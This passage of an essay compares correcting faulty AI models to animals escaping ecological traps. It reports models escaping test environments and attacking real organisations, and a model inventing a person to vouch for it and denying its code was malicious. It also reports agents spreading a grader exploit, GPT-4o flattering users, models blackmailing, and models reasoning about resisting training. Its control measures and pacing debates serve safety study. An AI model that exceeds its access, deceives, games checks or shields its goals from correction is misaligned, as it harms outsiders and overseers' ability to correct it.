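These replays began partway through attacks, when the models may already have been inclined to continue. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. The internal model may have originally stopped by chance, since it stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays from the same point.

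### Whether the incidents revealed a goal

Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that the models were pursuing anything beyond the assigned task, working with other agents or hiding what they did. Two of the models were also willing to give up. The early Opus 4.6 tried to stop during its run. When researchers replayed the internal model's run with permission to end an impossible task, it ended the task every time, within a few steps of losing its target. A model that wanted internet access for its own purposes would probably have been less willing to stop.

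In a separate test between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges with internet access deliberately switched on. In 19 cases, agents took unauthorised action online, and most of these cases involved Mythos 5. Willison recounts that in the most serious case, the model invented a second person to vouch for its work and denied that its code was malicious. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real harm. The deception served the assigned challenge, but it shows that the model can conceal what it is doing, even though it did not do so in Anthropic's four cases.

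The incidents therefore revealed a goal only in a broad sense. The models tended to finish the task even when this hurt other people, and the tendency caused harm outside the tests once they had internet access. There is little evidence that they had an aim of their own, such as avoiding replacement.

How a developer should retrain a model depends on why it entered a real system. If the model was misinformed, clearer instructions might be enough. If it persists recklessly, it needs practice at stopping. Anthropic has built training tasks for this by altering ordinary tasks so that no permitted method can complete them, then rewarding the model only for accepting failure. A model with a separate aim could learn to stop on these tasks and still pursue its aim elsewhere, so developers would have to find out what the aim was and train on situations where the model could act on it.

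Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, and produced one version of the model with them and one without. It released the one without them, partly because employees found it more usable and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a midpoint with a wider set of the tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the midpoint.

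Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation also resembles an animal's response to an outdated cue. Much of a model's training takes place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that the website or program was fake. The same reasoning became dangerous when the test environment was connected to real companies. Anthropic suggests that training in simulations may bias models towards believing they are in one, but it has not found a single root cause. It wants models to avoid aggressive actions even when they think nothing is real, because they may not be able to tell.

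### Removing access and retraining

Removing access was much quicker than retraining. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. By the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had added a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment or use an unexpected internet connection, ends the task and alerts a person. It also required outside testers to check that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, and to give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact that might be wrong.

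These measures change what a model can do and, in the case of the instructions, what it is told about its limits, but they leave the underlying tendency in place. Closing the connection works only if the model cannot get around the barrier. Claude used a connection that someone had left open, but OpenAI's models found a way out themselves. Developers also cannot keep every model offline indefinitely, because some uses, such as the UK institute's test, need internet access.

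Anthropic also paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks and repaired or removed many tasks that rewarded cheating. It had begun much of this work in the spring, before it knew of the incidents, and had not been tracking biased reasoning closely. The improvement in its newer models was therefore partly a side effect of other changes.

To measure it, Anthropic put several models into simulated versions of the incidents.

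| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking test | Attempted to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models did much better than Mythos 5, but in the hacking test they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, versions of which had attacked real organisations. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on that test, so comparing the newer models only with it exaggerates the progress. The second test, which used ordinary programming work, shows a clearer improvement over the older models too.

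The newer models committed severely harmful acts only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Developers cannot safely find out by testing a model on real companies. They should cut off access immediately, retrain the model, and then restore access in small steps with live monitoring. An absence of incidents while access is withdrawn is not evidence that the retraining worked.

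### Cheating that spreads between agents

Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved a single agent. Developers increasingly run many agents together, where a fault can spread between them before anyone finds it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, presents causal evidence that reward hacking can emerge and spread in such groups.

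Import AI (2026) reports that in a Google DeepMind study, 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematical problems had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to get fraudulent proofs accepted for the other 34. Some agents hesitated at first but adopted the exploit under competitive pressure. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where agents looking for good methods found the fraudulent ones. Teaching protected the young in the quoll model, but these agents passed on the harmful behaviour.

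Anthropic took months to notice most of its incidents. Developers have less time to correct cheating that spreads between agents, because each cheating agent can recruit others while the developer investigates. Suppose one agent cheats and another independently starts every five minutes. There will be 7 cheating agents after half an hour and 13 after an hour. If the number instead doubles every five minutes, there will be 64 after half an hour and 4,096 after an hour. Taking the extra half hour to respond nearly doubles the number of cheating agents in the first case and multiplies it by 64 in the second.

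Retraining alone is also too slow to stop an outbreak that spreads in minutes. The developer has to halt the agents or cut the links between them, and then remove the cheats from shared files and messages. Otherwise a retrained model could learn to cheat again from what earlier agents left behind.

It is less clear how much spread contributed to the incidents in real systems. Fortune reports that OpenAI's models used an internal message board to help each other before they entered Hugging Face's systems. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have mostly reached agents that were already misbehaving.

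## Where retraining an AI resembles escape from a trap and where it differs

Developers can sometimes restore the previous version of a faulty model instead of retraining it. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update caused GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

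OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, the company reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday message from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that all free users had the old version again and that paying users would probably have it later that day. The service had 500 million users, and the episode lasted about five days.

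OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release. Its general tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

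Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, so the millions of people talking to the model could notice it. Other faults may take much longer to find. For example, nobody was watching in the same way when Claude models entered real computer systems during tests.

A rollback also needs an earlier version without the fault. Restoring Claude Opus 3 would not have stopped the blackmail seen in Claude Opus 4, because Opus 3, released more than a year earlier, did it too. The closest parallel in the animal cases occurred when checkerspots that still preferred the old food plant returned to Schneider's Meadow. Their return took several years and depended on a population that happened to survive elsewhere.

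### What developers can do that selection cannot

Selection acts on whole animals. A butterfly that lays her eggs on pennycress loses those young, so she passes on fewer copies of all her genes, not just the ones that drew her to the plant. Training is more precise. For each batch of examples, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would affect the score, then adjusts each number in the direction that improves the score. No model has to be discarded, and the next adjustment can follow within seconds.

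Developers can also rerun a failure to find out what caused it. When baited quolls in the Kimberley did worse than unbaited ones, the researchers could list possible reasons but could not rerun the toad invasion. Anthropic, however, could replay its models' intrusions with the evidence or instructions changed, and it found different causes in different models.

Predators whose first toad was small could survive the mistake of eating it, though it still made them ill. A mistake in a properly sealed simulation harms nobody, so developers can let a model make thousands of them. This works less well if the model recognises the simulation and behaves differently there.

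A correction can also reach every copy of an AI at once. Each young grizzly has to learn for itself to avoid daylight, and most die before they learn enough. A company that runs an AI on its own computers can replace it for everyone in about a day. In the model of evolutionary rescue, heritability limits how much of the parents' advantage passes to their young, but new copies of a retrained AI carry the whole correction.

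### Shared faults, released weights and new abilities

Uniformity also makes a fault more dangerous. Some quolls were wary of toads before toads reached them, so natural selection could favour those animals. Copies of an AI model all have the same internal numbers, so a situation that triggers a fault in one will probably trigger it in many others.

The copies don't always act alike, because a model's output is partly random. Training can use this variation by rewarding the better attempts. But a model that nearly always misbehaves, as Claude Opus 4 did in one blackmail test, produces few good attempts to reward. Developers can make good attempts more common by adding instructions, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.

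Nobody can recall a model once its weights, the internal numbers that make it up, are public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Chinese model that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Its weights are public, so its developer, Zhipu AI, could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone delete the old one. Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that OpenAI could not have withdrawn its GPT-4o update if the model had been open.

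Models are also gaining abilities faster than developers have corrected some faults. METR, which tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. It then measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, mostly on software work. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every reanalysis, although the lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

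At that rate, task length more than doubles in four months, the time between Anthropic's report of the blackmail and its first corrected model. It nearly quadruples in seven months, which is how long the earliest of the Claude intrusions went unnoticed. People have more reason to grant access to a model that can use it, though greater capability does not itself bring new access. By the time a correction is ready, people may be giving models work that the corrective training never covered.

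No animal foresees selection, but *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that some AI models have reasoned about how training would change them. Such reasoning could help a model protect a goal from correction.

### The dispute over evolution as a guide

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely heavily on evolution to argue that advanced AI built with current methods would kill everyone. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* recounts how they use the example of contraception to ask why training should do better than evolution did. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book from the AI company Mechanize, they also argue that it would have been hard to predict that humans would come to enjoy ice cream, or that peacocks would grow huge,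 colourful tails. They expect it to be just as hard to predict what a trained AI will do once it has more power.

Mechanize objects that this is an analogy and that the argument lacks evidence. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a more specific objection. A sharp left turn is a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities, like the one humans seem to have made when civilisation took off. According to Pope, most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but the learning dies with them, and selection changes the species only slightly. Humans made their jump once they could pass on what they learned, because knowledge then built up much faster than genes could change. Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump in AI, because whatever a model learns stays in its weights, so training has no such bottleneck to remove.

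Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether. The same standard would rule out most comparisons between AI and anything else. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit disputes the biology, including the claim that each generation of animals loses everything it has learned. Bear cubs would be one exception if they pick up safer habits from their mothers, as Lamb and colleagues suggest they may.

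*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes a closer comparison. A breeder chooses which traits to favour, watches the results and can change course, much as developers do. The strongest evidence for this comparison is how much a little training can change a model. Training on a small amount of ethical advice nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests, and none of the animal populations changed an inborn preference nearly as quickly.

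Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that breeders, like AI developers, can select only for what they can see. Safety training corrected an Anthropic model that cheated on coding tasks, but only partly when the model worked as an agent rather than in conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about faults that stay hidden until a system has more options, and correcting visible faults does little to address that worry.

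Most of these objections don't undermine the comparison with ecological traps, because it assumes only that a preference suited to past conditions can cause harm in new ones. That has happened in both animals and AI models. But the animal cases can't be used to predict how fast a model will change, because a generation of selection doesn't correspond to any particular amount of training.

### The first critical try

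An animal can learn to avoid a trap only if it survives its mistake, and a population can escape through selection only if some of its members avoided that mistake. Similarly, retraining can correct a mistake in an AI system only if people are still able to carry it out. Yudkowsky's argument about the "first critical try" concerns a mistake that would leave nobody able to retrain the system.

While AI systems are too weak to do irreversible harm, developers can study their faults and try again. Once a system is strong enough, a single harmful act could prevent further attempts, so developers would have to succeed the first time, using only what they had learned from weaker systems. *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, an essay by a critic of the book, describes the book's core argument in similar terms: as AI systems get smarter, they gain new options, and early attempts to control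 them work less well.

This argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive gradually, because developers would see limited versions of a fault before the worst one and could withhold access while they worked on it. The intrusions of 2026, which did limited harm, were such warnings. Warnings help more when the lessons from them carry over to new situations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's lessons only partly did.

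Irreversible harm doesn't have to mean extinction. A model might destroy the only copy of some medical records, or publish instructions for a weapon. Suppose that a fault appears 50 times a day and that each appearance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing irreversible harm. If the events are independent, the chance that such harm happens at least once in t days of use is

1 − 0.999^(50t).

| What the developer does | Times the fault appears | Chance of irreversible harm |
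|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the model 4 days after the fault begins | 200 | 18% |
| Notices the fault after 30 days, then takes 4 days to withdraw the model | 1,700 | 82% |
| Retrains for 90 days with the model still in use | 4,500 | 99% |
| Withdraws after 4 days and retrains offline, then restores the model for 90 days with a tenth of the fault left | 650 | 48% |

Once the model is offline, retraining can take three months or a year without adding to the risk, at least if no other copies are running. The time before withdrawal matters far more. But even a response as quick as OpenAI's would leave an 18 percent chance of irreversible harm, which most people would consider much too high. The developer would have to find faults like this one before release.

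The answer depends heavily on the invented figure of 1 in 1,000. If the chance of irreversible harm per appearance were 1 in 1,000,000, 90 days of use would carry a risk of less than half a percent. Developers would seldom know which figure was closer, and finding out by experience would be dangerous. They would need about 3,000 appearances without irreversible harm, or 60 days of use, to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the chance was below 1 in 1,000. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the probability of irreversible harm within those 60 days would be 95 percent.

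### Slowing down to gain time

Developers might find more faults in time if they built new models more slowly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the growth in their models' abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay.

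After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The gain is small because research, and therefore most progress, would continue during the delay. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. All these figures are very uncertain.

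Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but both estimated delays are much shorter than that.

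But six weeks spent improving a model's alignment could prevent a fault in that model even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they otherwise would. The 14-day wait does less to prevent such faults, because it applies only to research on improving future models and still allows other uses.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule. A company could use a new model only for safety testing until a set number of days after registering it with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. An auditor could make an exception for a corrected model if a harmful one was already causing damage. Without that exception, the rule would hold back corrections as well as new faults.

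A waiting period helps only if the tests can find the problem, and OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o.

Gradual change helped populations in the model of evolutionary rescue because they kept adapting throughout. Slower AI development would help in the same way only if developers used the time to find and correct faults.

People disagree sharply about how much slowing is enough. Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the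 Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop.

A coordinated slowdown would also need preparation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that the world does not yet have these tools, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

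### Cases missing from the record

The animal cases may make escape look more common than it is. If a trap wiped out a population before any biologist arrived, nobody would know the trap had existed. Singer and Parmesan could describe the extinction at Schneider's Meadow because researchers had been working there since at least 1980. The wary quolls and black snakes of Queensland come from populations that survived the toads, but many other quoll populations did not.

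There is probably also a bias in the other direction. Biologists would have little reason to study a population that learned to avoid a new danger within a season, while conservationists pay close attention to animals in trouble. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so a handful of well-studied cases can show how populations escape but not how often they do.

The record of AI faults has similar gaps. Anthropic found its intrusions only when it went looking for them, and Google disclosed its own only when asked. The record omits faults that nobody has noticed or that companies have kept private. It would also omit any fault that left nobody to record it, so the absence of such a disaster so far is weak evidence that one is unlikely.
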